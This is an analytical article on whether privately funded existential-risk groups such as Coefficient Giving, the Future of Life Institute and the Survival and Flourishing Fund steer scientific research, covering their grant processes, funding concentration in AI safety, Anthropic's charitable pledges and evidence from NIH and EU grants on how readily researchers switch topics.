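# Can privately funded existential-risk groups steer scientific research? The objections and the evidence

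## The groups, how they fund research, and what they are accused of

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, as in a pandemic with no survivors, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, as in a worldwide tyranny that never ends. Some definitions are narrower. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, a University of Cambridge web page for prospective donors, limits the term to threats to the existence of the whole species. An existential-risk funder is a private foundation, fund or charity that pays for research because it may reduce existential risk. The research is mostly about artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear war. Many of these funders come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

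Supporters of private funding argue that governments, companies and universities neglect existential risk. The usual argument is economic. Everyone gains from a lower risk of extinction, including people who paid nothing for it, and most of those who would gain are not yet born, so no government or company receives more than a small share of the benefit. In universities, careers depend on results that colleagues in an established discipline can check, and research on an event that has never happened is hard to check. For AI, some donors also point to competition. Cari Tuna, who chairs the largest existential-risk funder, told Forbes India that hundreds of billions of dollars are going into making AI more capable, while managing the risks takes coordination across companies and countries.

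The argument that this research is neglected is stronger than the direct evidence for it. An undated notice, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER funding update new sponsors*, describes a bid to the European Research Council, a public funder, for "A New Science of Existential Risk". The council ranked the bid highly but did not select it in the final round, and private sponsors paid for the centre's workshops, fundraising and media work over the following year. This fits the donors' account, but one refusal is weak evidence because good proposals in old, well-funded subjects also fail in final rounds.

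### Five kinds of group

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest of these funders. Most of its money comes from Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its staff investigate possible grants and recommend them to the couple's foundation and to other donors. They choose causes by importance (how many people a problem affects, and how badly), neglectedness (how little others spend on it) and tractability (whether a donor could make real progress). Existential risk is one part of the work; according to Forbes India, the largest share of the couple's giving has gone to global health. Coefficient Giving also pays for field-building, meaning courses, fellowships, prizes and meetings that bring people into a research area.

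The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, is a campaigning charity that also gives grants. It is best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. According to FLI's *Finances*, somewhat more than half of its 2025 spending went to grants and about an eighth to media and outreach. One donor supplied 99% of its revenue that year, according to its *Financial Statements*.

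The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also sits on FLI's board. It uses regranting, in which several outside people each decide where part of the money goes.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, receives donor funding. Tallinn founded it in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. "None of this would be possible without the backing of donors," its staff write in *Support us*. Some of that backing came through SFF, which had given the centre over $200,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. So the five kinds of group have some people in common.

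Eric Klien, an online-dating entrepreneur, founded the last group, the Lifeboat Foundation, in Nevada in 2002. Its advisory boards have more than 3,000 members, including Nobel laureates, but a long list of eminent advisers is a poor guide to how much a group can change in science. The foundation has very little money, and it concedes that most board members "don't do much individually". Its staff choose small grants with input from the boards.

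### The path of a grant

In 2025 Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University received a $170,000 funding recommendation through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists the amounts. With these and the fund's rules, readers can trace the money most of the way from donor to paper.

Tallinn publishes his philanthropic priorities as guidance for each round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2026 the fund's organisers also opened separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, partly to reach projects that earlier rounds had not supported. A donor's preferences probably have the widest effect when the donor chooses which areas to fund, because that happens before any scientist has written a proposal.

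The 2025 call for proposals had a Main Track and two specialised tracks, for Fairness and Freedom. Applicants could flag their work for either specialised track. A call of this kind gives researchers a reason to change how they describe a project, which takes an afternoon, or to change the research itself. Outsiders can't easily tell which they have done.

Other funders are more specific about the work they want. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* advertises an FLI award that funds students for five years if they work on AI existential safety. Coefficient Giving closed a call on AI governance in January 2026 and moved staff time towards finding gaps that its own people consider critical, according to a notice reposted by Granted AI, a grants database. In its science and global health programme, which is separate from its existential-risk work, staff usually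 approach researchers first and shape the proposal with them, according to another Granted AI listing.

**Selection.** An applicant to SFF normally has to obtain a Speculation Grant first. This is a quick early payment approved by "speculators", who are chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers. The organisers note that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one, but this figure leaves out applications that were turned down for a Speculation Grant and never evaluated. The Cornell lab received a Speculation Grant of $40,000.

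Twelve "recommenders" then judged the 2025 applications. For each applicant, a recommender drew a marginal utility function, a curve estimating how much good each additional dollar would do. Tallinn drew similar curves for how much he wanted to defer to each recommender. Software used both sets of curves to simulate many ways of delegating the money, and Tallinn could adjust the final amounts. All $170,000 for the Cornell lab came from the three Fairness Track recommenders and none from the Main or Freedom Tracks, which suggests that the choice of judges can matter as much as the choice of subject.

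Two Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, also lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-risk group that was recommended for about $1.6 million in the same round. Nearly all of that came from the Freedom Track, on which neither man sat, so the figures are not evidence that they steered money to their own group. The overlap does show that the people who recommend grants and the people who receive them belong to a small circle.

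SFF labels the Cornell grant "general support", which specifies no experiment or conclusion. Wang's group can decide what to investigate, which methods to use, and what to publish, which is scientific freedom in the ordinary sense. The donor has no formal say in these decisions, although researchers may still think about their next grant application while they write the paper.

A lab that has received SFF money must apply again for more, and the recommenders change from round to round. Researchers therefore do not have to please one permanent official, but they also cannot count on further funding. The five-year FLI fellowship delays this problem for most of a doctorate.

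**Publicity.** After a paper is published, a funder can choose whether to bring it to journalists and legislators. If only the alarming papers get a press campaign, the public can get a skewed impression even when all the papers are sound. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) pays for public communication directly. Its *2025 Grants* include money for online content about AI risk from HITRECORD, a film and television company, and for an investigative project called "Unmasking AI". FLI says it has no editorial control over the reporting of "Unmasking AI" but attaches no such statement to the HITRECORD grant.

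### Five objections

Critics often make several complaints about this money at once. They need to be considered separately, because evidence for one may not support another.

1. The money changes which questions scientists study. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019 that Open Philanthropy's grants were concentrating experts on a narrow and extremely unlikely class of biological risk. The term for this effect is agenda steering.
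2. It crowds out other work. Crowding out means that money or attention for one topic reduces what another topic gets. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI systems already in use, has argued that the emphasis on speculative dangers draws resources away from people whom AI is hurting now.
3. It tilts findings. A pseudonymous blogger, 1a3orn, argued in 2023 that a much-cited set of papers on AI and bioterrorism, several of them from groups with Open Philanthropy money, offered policymakers the appearance of evidence with little behind it. Two mechanisms could produce such a lean. Sponsorship bias is a tendency of funded studies to reach findings that suit the funder. A selection effect arises when the funder picks people who already share its view, so that nobody has to bend anything.
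4. It silences critics. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who published a critique of existential-risk studies in 2021, reported warnings that it could cost them funding. When researchers hold back questions or criticism for fear of losing money or standing, the result is a chilling effect.
5. The groups use it to restrict other scientists. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told FLI's president Max Tegmark in 2023 that warnings like his gave ammunition to people lobbying for a ban on open AI research.

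The groups' general reply is that they pay for work that others neglect and leave researchers free to do it as they see fit.

That reply answers some complaints better than others. Filling a gap is a good answer to the charge of crowding out, provided the new money did not pull people away from other work. Freedom for grantees is relevant to the charges that funders tilt findings and silence critics. Neither point addresses the complaint about restrictions, because they affect scientists who may never have taken the money. Some groups defend restriction in principle. In its mission statement, reproduced in LittleSis' *Lifeboat Foundation*, the Lifeboat Foundation accepts that society might sometimes give up a technological capacity "in the public interest". It gives as an example its opposition to the US government's posting the recipe for the 1918 influenza virus online.

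The Future of Life Institute (FLI) states that Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who is by far its largest donor, has no formal or informal role in its decisions, and that Tallinn, who has also given money, takes part only as one of five directors. If this is true, it limits Buterin's influence over FLI, but it doesn't settle how much influence FLI has over the people it funds.

### Influence and distortion

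Agenda steering means causing researchers to study different questions than they would have without the funder. Counting grants, or papers that thank a funder, is not enough to show steering, because the researchers might have studied the same questions anyway.

Take an invented field of 100 biosecurity researchers, ten of whom study engineered pandemics. A donor arrives, and five years later the number is 30. Suppose that a frightening natural outbreak would have raised it to 15 in any case. Then:

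steering = researchers with the donor − researchers without the donor = 30 − 15 = 15

The donor moved 15 people, although the topic grew by 20. If the grants had gone only to people who were going to study engineered pandemics anyway, the donor would have steered no one, however large the grants were. Nobody observes how many people would have worked on the topic without the donor (here, 15), so an investigator has to estimate that number, for instance by following similar researchers who narrowly missed a grant. How many people a donor moves will depend partly on switching cost, which is what a researcher loses in time, skill and reputation by moving to a new topic. Where that cost is high, even generous grants may move few people.

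All funders influence research in this way, including public ones. The European Research Council influenced research when it rejected the Cambridge proposal, and would also have done so by accepting it. The private donors do not hide their aim. Forbes India describes Tuna and Moskovitz as often trying to shape the work of AI companies through research, policy advocacy and lobbying.

Distortion is a stronger charge, that the funder has moved research away from the priorities it ought to have, so judging it requires a standard for those priorities. In the invented field, one standard would be that attention should follow expected deaths. Ordinary outbreaks there kill a million people a year, and an engineered pandemic would kill four billion. If the chance of an engineered pandemic is 1 in 10,000 each year, it accounts for 400,000 expected deaths a year, or 29% of the total, so having 30 of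 every 100 researchers work on it is about right. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the share falls to 4%, and the donor has drawn far too many researchers to the topic. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the share rises to 80%, and the topic is still neglected.

Every case involved steering 15 researchers. Only the probability differed, and no one has a reliable way to measure it. People can also use standards other than expected deaths. Someone who counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will want more work on the topic even at very low odds, while someone who thinks voters or scientists should set priorities may object to the donor's role whatever the odds are. Data on grants and careers could in principle establish how many people moved, but not which standard is right. Donors face the same difficulty, because calling a subject neglected implies that it gets less attention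 than it should.

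## How much of a field's money comes from one source

The simplest way to check a claim that a funder steered a field is to divide the funder's yearly spending by the field's total. A funder that supplies 1% of the money is unlikely to have changed what many researchers work on, while one that supplies 70% could have. The share only indicates how much influence the funder could have had, since researchers may keep their topics if switching is too difficult. It also depends on which research one counts as part of the field.

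### Coefficient Giving's share of three fields

Coefficient Giving, the largest existential-risk funder, committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, about twice its 2024 figure, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year.

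The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the best guide to the other donors. It covers eleven funders, which together expect to give about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $1 billion of that. The next largest are Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, at $350 million; the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, at $250 million; and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, at $100 million. The other seven expect to give less than $100 million combined.

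Totals for wider fields are rougher. For AI as a whole, the estimate starts from Tuna's remark that hundreds of billions of dollars are going into making AI more capable. Much of that money buys chips and data centres, so the table uses a range for research spending, from $20 billion (a tenth of $200 billion) to the full $200 billion.

Spending on safety inside companies is even harder to measure. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps research relevant to safety and interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally) in-house because it has both public benefit and commercial value. An accountant could record the same project as safety or as product development. For the arithmetic, the table uses a guess of $1 billion to $5 billion for all companies combined.

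| Field | Assumed total for 2026 | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|---|
| All AI research | $20 billion to $200 billion | 5% to 0.5% |
| AI safety research, including companies | $2.8 billion to $6.8 billion | 36% to 15% |
| AI safety research outside companies | $1.8 billion | 56% |

Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is a tiny share of the funding for AI research but more than half of the funding for AI safety research outside companies. A defender can truthfully cite the first share, and a critic can truthfully cite the second.

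A sensible way to choose between them is to ask what other money the researchers could have applied for. A doctoral student who wants to study AI safety at a university can't apply for money spent on data centres, so the bottom row fits her most closely. An experienced engineer with an offer from Anthropic has more choices, so the middle row fits him better.

Even the 56% figure is rough. The total leaves out governments and universities, which overstates Coefficient Giving's share. It also counts some money twice, such as when Coefficient Giving funds a group that then makes its own grants, which understates the share. Several entries are extrapolations; the Longview figure, for example, doubles what the adviser moved in the first half of the year. Some of the money in every entry pays for courses, policy work or communication, so these shares describe a field's funding more than its research.

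The 2026 total also probably overstates what grantees will spend that year, because it counts multi-year grants in full. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together these grants add more than $138 million to the 2026 total, but they pay out about $58 million a year if spread evenly.

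For 2025, the *AI safety funder bulletin* attributes $400 million of roughly $550 million to Coefficient Giving, or 73%. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million, the share is 70%. The difference may come from what each count includes, since the bulletin adds up public grants from two of the organisation's funds. Another forum post, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, uses organisations' websites to classify the 89 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025, and puts 86% of about $34 million under AI. That is about $29 million, compared with $35 million in the bulletin. Using this lower figure changes Coefficient Giving's share by less than one percentage point.

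### A concentration index

One funder's share leaves out how the rest of the money is divided. A researcher whom the main funder has turned down is better off with three other sizeable funders than with thirty tiny ones. Economists use a concentration index for this, the sum of the squared shares:

index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first funder's share of the total, s₂ the second's, and so on. Suppose that four funders supply 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent of a field's money. Then:

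index = 0.60² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42

Squaring gives large funders extra weight. The 60% funder contributes 0.36 of the 0.42, or 86% of the index. A field with a single funder scores 1, and a field with n equal funders scores 1/n. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same score, about 2.4 in the example.

For the funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the concentration index fell from about 0.55 in 2025 to 0.37 in 2026, equivalent to a change from 1.8 equal-sized funders to 2.7. Private AI safety funding became less concentrated even though Coefficient Giving more than doubled its own giving, because Longview's giving grew faster and the OpenAI Foundation entered the field.

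The index treats each organisation as an independent source, but some are not. Lightcone Commons, a new grant-making scheme that the bulletin counts as a separate funder, got its first money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others. Coefficient Giving relies on Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. It directed around $1 billion in 2025, of which over $200 million came from other donors, so Good Ventures supplied about 80%. Good Ventures' share of its AI safety funding may well be higher, since much of the outside money Coefficient Giving has announced was for global health.

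### How other research funding compares

Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási (2024), in *Mapping philanthropic support of science*, measured private giving to American research institutions as a whole. From 3.6 million tax forms that US nonprofits filed between 2010 and 2019, they extracted 926,124 grants to universities and research institutes, worth $208 billion. This total is larger than private spending on research, because donors earmark only 30% to 40% of their gifts to universities for research.

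The top 200 funders, 0.3% of all funders, supplied 66% of the money, but no single funder came near Coefficient Giving's position in AI safety. The Gates Foundation, the study's example of an exceptionally large funder, gave about $6.5 billion, or 3%. The concentration index cannot exceed the largest funder's share, so if nobody gave more than Gates, the index for American science philanthropy was at most about 0.03. This comparison is a little unfair because a single discipline will nearly always have fewer funders than science as a whole. Comparing AI safety with another young field of similar size would be fairer.

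Shekhtman and colleagues also tested whether donors favour nearby institutions. They compared the real grants with a random model that reassigned grants across the country but kept the number each recipient received. About 35% of real grants stayed in the donor's home state, compared with 5% in the model. These in-state grants made up 49% of the money. Even 27 large foundations with a declared scientific mission gave an average of 30% of their money in-state. The researchers attribute this partly to local loyalty and partly to closer professional and social ties.

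The in-state share of the money also depends on what is counted. The 2022 preprint *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science*, by Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, puts it at 67% before removing special cases, such as foundations that exist to pass money to one university, and 49% afterwards.

Funders also tended to keep supporting the same recipients. Of the funder-recipient pairs in one year, 69% appeared again the next year, compared with 8% in a randomised network. After two consecutive years of support, the chance of another grant was over 80%, and after seven it was nearly 90%. The typical grant was about as large after seven years as at the start. Stable funding lets researchers take on long projects, but it also puts newcomers without a funder at a disadvantage.

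Shekhtman and colleagues found that two funders who shared one recipient were 135 times as likely to share another as two funders picked at random. A field can therefore gain new funders and have a lower concentration index while the same institutions keep receiving the money.

For AI, the usual comparison is with large technology companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, with funders' names taken from the acknowledgements. Companies funded 4,801 of the papers, which is 16% of the 29,991 with any named funder and about 10% of the total. The yearly share of all papers peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022.

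These figures are lower bounds, because authors sometimes forget to thank a funder and the method misses support given as computing power or data. Acknowledgements also leave out wider financial ties. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study of leading journals, which found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications had at least one author with financial links to Big Tech.

The technology industry's 16% and Coefficient Giving's 56% are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of papers across all of AI and the second is a share of dollars in AI safety alone. The larger figure therefore doesn't make Coefficient Giving the greater danger to independent research. Its share of all AI research is at most a few percent, while companies fund a tenth or more of the papers and also employ many of the researchers. Coefficient Giving is the bigger presence only in AI safety,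 and only if one excludes the companies' own safety teams.

### When a funder leaves

A funder's large share of a field's money can overstate how much grantees depend on it, because they might find the money elsewhere. One way to test this is to look at what grantees do after a funder withdraws. They depended on it if they close or change subject, but less than its share suggested if they replace the lost money and carry on with the same work.

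The FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed with the exchange in November 2022. Transformer, a publication funded primarily by Coefficient Giving, reported in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) that the collapse hurt charities that had counted on promised grants. Some grantees also faced clawbacks, legal demands to return money they had already received.

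A funder's share of a lab's budget can understate the harm of losing that funder if the lab must also return money it has already received, which is called a clawback. Suppose a lab has a budget of $1 million a year and gets 40% of it from one fund. If next year's grant doesn't arrive, the lab is short by $400,000. If it must also return last year's grant, it is short by $800,000, or 80% of a year's budget.

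The FTX case is a useful but imperfect test. The fraud at the exchange had nothing to do with the quality of the research, but technology shares fell heavily in the same year, including those of Facebook's parent company, the source of Moskovitz's fortune. The donors most likely to step in had therefore also become poorer.

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity that funds research on the welfare of wild animals, says effective altruists learned from the collapse of FTX not to rely too heavily on any one funder (*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL in 2026). The figures for AI safety only partly support this. Three years after the collapse, one funder still supplied about 70% of the listed money.

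The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear security grants was planned, so grantees had time to look for other support. Their chances of finding it depended on how many other funders the field had. Long-standing grantees may be the least prepared for such an exit. In the American data, a funding relationship that had lasted seven years had a nearly 90% chance of continuing, so a research centre with such a funder had good reason to hire people on the assumption that the money would last.

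Good Ventures' decision in 2024 to stop funding some research areas was a different kind of case, because the donor still had its money but narrowed its interests. A total for the whole field can hide a change like this. Suppose a donor gives $500 million a year across many areas, then drops one where it had been providing $8 million of the $10 million in annual funding. Its overall giving falls by less than 2%, but the area it left loses 80% of its money. After Good Ventures' decision, what was then Open Philanthropy needed another donor for any grant in a dropped area.

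The departures of MacArthur and Good Ventures show that large funders do leave, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the research, but not how much work stopped as a result. To measure how much each field depended on its funder, an investigator needs the funder's share of the field's money in the last year before it left, and the budgets, staff and publications of its former grantees for several years afterwards.

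### The Anthropic money

The AI company Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to the Associated Press. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. That 80% was worth $112 billion at the offering price, roughly fourteen times what Coefficient Giving and its predecessor had directed to all causes since 2014.

In February, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer had put the founders' same pledge at $37.8 billion, using a Forbes estimate that each founder held about 1.8% of the company. Over the next nine months, the share price rose while the pledge stayed the same. The shares then fell, and by 24 November they were below the offering price, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* (2026). At a valuation of exactly $1 trillion, the pledge would be worth about $75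 billion.

Staff and the company have made commitments of their own. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* (2026) relays an estimate by the news site TechCrunch in three parts:

- about $80 billion in the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which is to hold 5% of the company's shares
- about $23 billion in shares pledged by employees
- about $53 billion in shares from Anthropic to match those pledges, at up to three for one

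Together with the founders' pledge, this makes about $268 billion, or 18% of a $1.5 trillion company. Anthropic itself says roughly 20% of its shares are meant for the "public good", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* (2026).

The estimate for the fund is based on a share price of about $95. At the offering price of $83, the fund would hold about $70 billion. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50%. A 50% rise could more than double the fund's value, because the fund would then own 7% of a company worth one and a half times as much.

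None of this money is in a research budget yet. The founders' pledge is voluntary, and they can revoke it (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some may put them in accounts that hold donations for years before a charity receives anything. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. The examples given of its possible uses are large gifts to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people, such as workers who lose out to AI. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the employees' money will go to effective altruist and AI safety groups, but nobody knows how much.

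Whether it would spread the funding of AI safety or concentrate it further depends on who makes the decisions. Suppose that the founders give their $112 billion evenly over 20 years and that a quarter goes to AI safety, which is $1.4 billion a year. Adding this to the $1.8 billion from existing funders gives three quite different results:

| Who decides on the extra $1.4 billion | Concentration index |
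|---|---|
| Nobody (no extra money, as in 2026) | 0.37 |
| Seven founders, separately and equally | 0.15 |
| One new joint fund | 0.31 |
| Coefficient Giving | 0.59 |

Coefficient Giving is well placed to receive some of this money, because it already invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that other organisations had a great deal of room and that "I do not expect us to play an overwhelmingly dominant role". Longview and other advisers are competing for the same donors, so the last row is an extreme case.

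The second row may be too hopeful, because the field could have many more funders than in 2022 and still lose a large part of its income at once. Seven founders who decide separately would still have made their money at one company. A fall in its share price would shrink all seven budgets together, along with the employees' gifts, the matching shares and the fund. Some of the existing money is exposed to the same risk, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025.

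New donors might also pay for much the same work. Coefficient Giving is expanding its grantees partly so that they can make good use of later donors' money. By then, the organisations that look most ready for a large grant will often be ones that Coefficient Giving chose and helped to grow. If the new donors' grants overlap with existing ones, as grants do in American science philanthropy, the index would fall, but a researcher with an unfashionable proposal would find it almost as hard to get money as before.

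## Whether researchers follow the money: evidence from other fields

Even a funder with most of a field's money won't get researchers to change topic if switching is more trouble than the grants are worth to them. Economists have measured the difficulty of switching most closely in American medical research, where a government agency regularly offers money for topics it chooses. Most of the evidence on private funders is historical.

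### When a move pays

Economists treat the choice of topic as a comparison of gains and costs. In a simple version, a researcher applies for a grant on a new topic if:

p × G > s × d

Here p is her chance of winning the grant, G is what it would add to the funding she would have had anyway, d is the distance between her old topic and the new one, and s is her cost per unit of that distance. The right-hand side, s × d, is her switching cost. She incurs much of it before she knows the result, because a convincing proposal needs background reading, collaborators and some early findings. The formula therefore multiplies only the gain by her chance of winning.

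Take an invented example. A small funder offers grants of $200,000 on top of researchers' usual funding, and a quarter of applicants win, so the expected gain from applying is $50,000. Three researchers consider it:

| Researcher | Distance | Cost per step | Switching cost | Applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year doctoral student | 8 steps | $2,000 | $16,000 | Yes |
| Professor in a neighbouring subject | 1 step | $40,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
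| Professor in a distant subject | 6 steps | $40,000 | $240,000 | No |

The student starts furthest from the topic but has no laboratory or reputation to leave behind. The distant professor would apply only if the grant were more than $960,000. Even if the funder quadrupled it to $800,000, her expected gain would be only $200,000. A funder with $2 million a year can make ten grants of $200,000 but only two of $960,000, so it will mostly attract students and researchers already working near the topic.

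Competition makes this harder. If more people apply and the chance of winning falls to 10%, the expected gain drops to $20,000. The neighbouring professor then stays where she is and only the student applies.

A funder can also make it easier for researchers to switch topics instead of offering larger grants. Courses and fellowships do this, which is one reason field-building may change a research area more than the same money spent on professors' projects.

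### Targeted calls in medical research

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, mostly pays for projects that scientists propose themselves. It also issues targeted calls, many of which set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the Harvard economist Kyle Myers used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change the direction of a scientist's research.

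In the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers describes pairing scientists with the funding calls they could have answered, which gave 20.2 million pairs. Scientists applied in only about 1 in 1,800 of them. For each pair, he compared the text of the call with the scientist's earlier papers, using the algorithm behind the "related articles" feature of PubMed, a database of medical papers. The algorithm rates two documents as similar if both make heavy use of the same rare terms. Myers then estimated how much the chance of applying rose with the money on offer and with similarity, allowing for the number of rivals each scientist would expect. Dividing the effect of similarity by the effect of money gives the extra funding needed to make a scientist as likely to apply to a less similar call.

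Researchers needed much more money to make even a modest change of topic. A change of one standard deviation in a project's similarity to their earlier work had the same effect on applications as a fourfold rise in expected funding. Myers gives the example of a team that has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A similar next project would be a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and a typical one would be a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Getting the team to choose the typical project over the similar one would take about four times the expected money.

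Earlier versions of the work put this in dollars. *The elasticity of science* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the abstract of a draft in which the fourfold rise came to an extra $1 million a year. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million for changing direction by 30%, more than NIH awards through any of its common grants. He adds that changes of this size are common in the data. Since hardly anyone gets $4 million for making one, scientists must often change direction for reasons other than a grant.

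First-year awards under the targeted calls were only about 9% larger than ordinary awards in the same research area and year. The calls mostly drew scientists already close to the topic. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had roughly 100 times as large an effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile.

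Winning an NIH grant temporarily changed what scientists studied. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call for proposals. Both effects faded after four to five years. A single grant is therefore unlikely to redirect a career, but a long run of renewed grants might, and such runs are common in American science philanthropy.

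These estimates leave out the people who should be easiest to move, such as first-year students, because nearly all NIH applicants are trained, published scientists. In one of Myers's samples, "new investigators", NIH's term for people without an earlier major grant from the agency, made up about 20% of applicants to the targeted calls, compared with 26% of applicants for ordinary grants. This is weak evidence against the idea that newcomers follow money more readily, because most new investigators have already spent about a decade on a specialty.

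The choice of topics may also affect the estimates. NIH staff told Myers that they use the calls to fill gaps in what the agency funds, much as existential-risk funders look for neglected subjects. If scientists avoid those subjects because they dislike them, some of the measured cost of switching reflects that dislike rather than the distance from their earlier work. Members of Congress also ask for calls on particular diseases and tend to pick ones with good scientific prospects, which would lower the measured cost.

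The figures are probably too high for research on AI. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, while a computer scientist who moves from image recognition to AI safety can keep most of her tools. Other obstacles may be just as large, particularly the loss of standing among colleagues. Myers cites work by the economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, who found that researchers from neighbouring fields move in when a prominent scientist dies early. Myers attributes this to the removal of barriers such as strong competition or gatekeepers.

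### What researchers do with a larger grant

Targeted calls tie money to a topic, but some existential-risk grants do not, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's "general support" for the Cornell lab. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked American professors what they would do with money they could spend on any research project. They emailed 131,672 people at about 150 of the largest research universities and used 4,175 replies. Each professor read about an imaginary grant of between $100,000 and $2 million, lasting two to ten years, with the size and length drawn at random. The professor then chose the two most important changes the grant would make possible, from a list of five:

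- enlarging ongoing projects (chosen by 61%)
- taking on riskier projects (53%)
- working faster (36%)
- pursuing projects less related to current work (33%)
- making results more accurate or reliable (17%)

Myers and Tham estimate that going from the smallest grant to the largest would raise the share of professors choosing the first option by about 8 percentage points and lower the share choosing less related projects by about 5. The rise is statistically significant, but the fall is not after adjusting for the ten effects they tested (p = 0.12), so it could be chance. The study found no sign that larger grants pushed professors towards new topics.

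Myers and Tham suggest that new projects need things that are hard to get quickly, such as a postdoctoral researcher with the right skills. In their account, a small grant is enough for a first look at a new topic, but a new project can't use all of a large one, so the professor spends it on existing work. The spending plans fit this account, because with larger grants professors planned to spend a bigger share on their own salary and training and a smaller share on students and staff, who may do much of the exploring. Another possibility is that professors are cautious and prefer to put large sums into projects they already understand.

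The professors had to pick exactly two options, so their answers show their priorities but not how much of each option they would pursue. Someone with $2 million could enlarge her current project and still explore more than she would with $100,000. The money was also hypothetical, and only 3% of those emailed completed the survey, although respondents had similar grants and publication records to everyone else. An earlier study by Azoulay and colleagues found that biomedical scientists with grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, changed direction more often than scientists with NIH grants. The institute's grants are larger, last longer and carry fewer conditions, and any of these could explain the difference.

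Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on those without tenure. But on average, professors would give up only about $57,000 of a $782,000 grant to make it last a year longer.

All these effects were small. Myers and Tham conclude that the design of a grant probably matters more for who applies than for how the winners work. If the same is true of AI safety, a general-support grant will mostly let a lab do more of what it was already doing. The grant could still steer research through hiring, because the lab's new students will study its questions instead of the ones they would have studied elsewhere.

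### Proposals and papers

The European Union rewrites its health research programme every seven years and invites proposals on topics it has defined. Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research*, tested whether this changes the research. They used software to sort the titles and abstracts of 26,510 EU and NIH projects into five kinds of research, from basic biomedical research to health management and policy. They then sorted the resulting papers in the same way.

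The mix of projects changed a great deal between two successive EU programmes. In the first, which the study dates to 2008–2014, most kinds of research had similar shares. In the second, more than a third of the projects were about health management and policy, and fewer than 5% were basic biomedical research. The mix barely changed in programmes that let scientists choose the topic. Basic biomedical research made up over 80% of the European Research Council's life science projects in both periods, and in one large NIH programme its share fell only from 72% to 67%.

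The papers from the EU programme shifted in the same direction, but by less. The share on basic biomedical research fell, but it was still the largest category.

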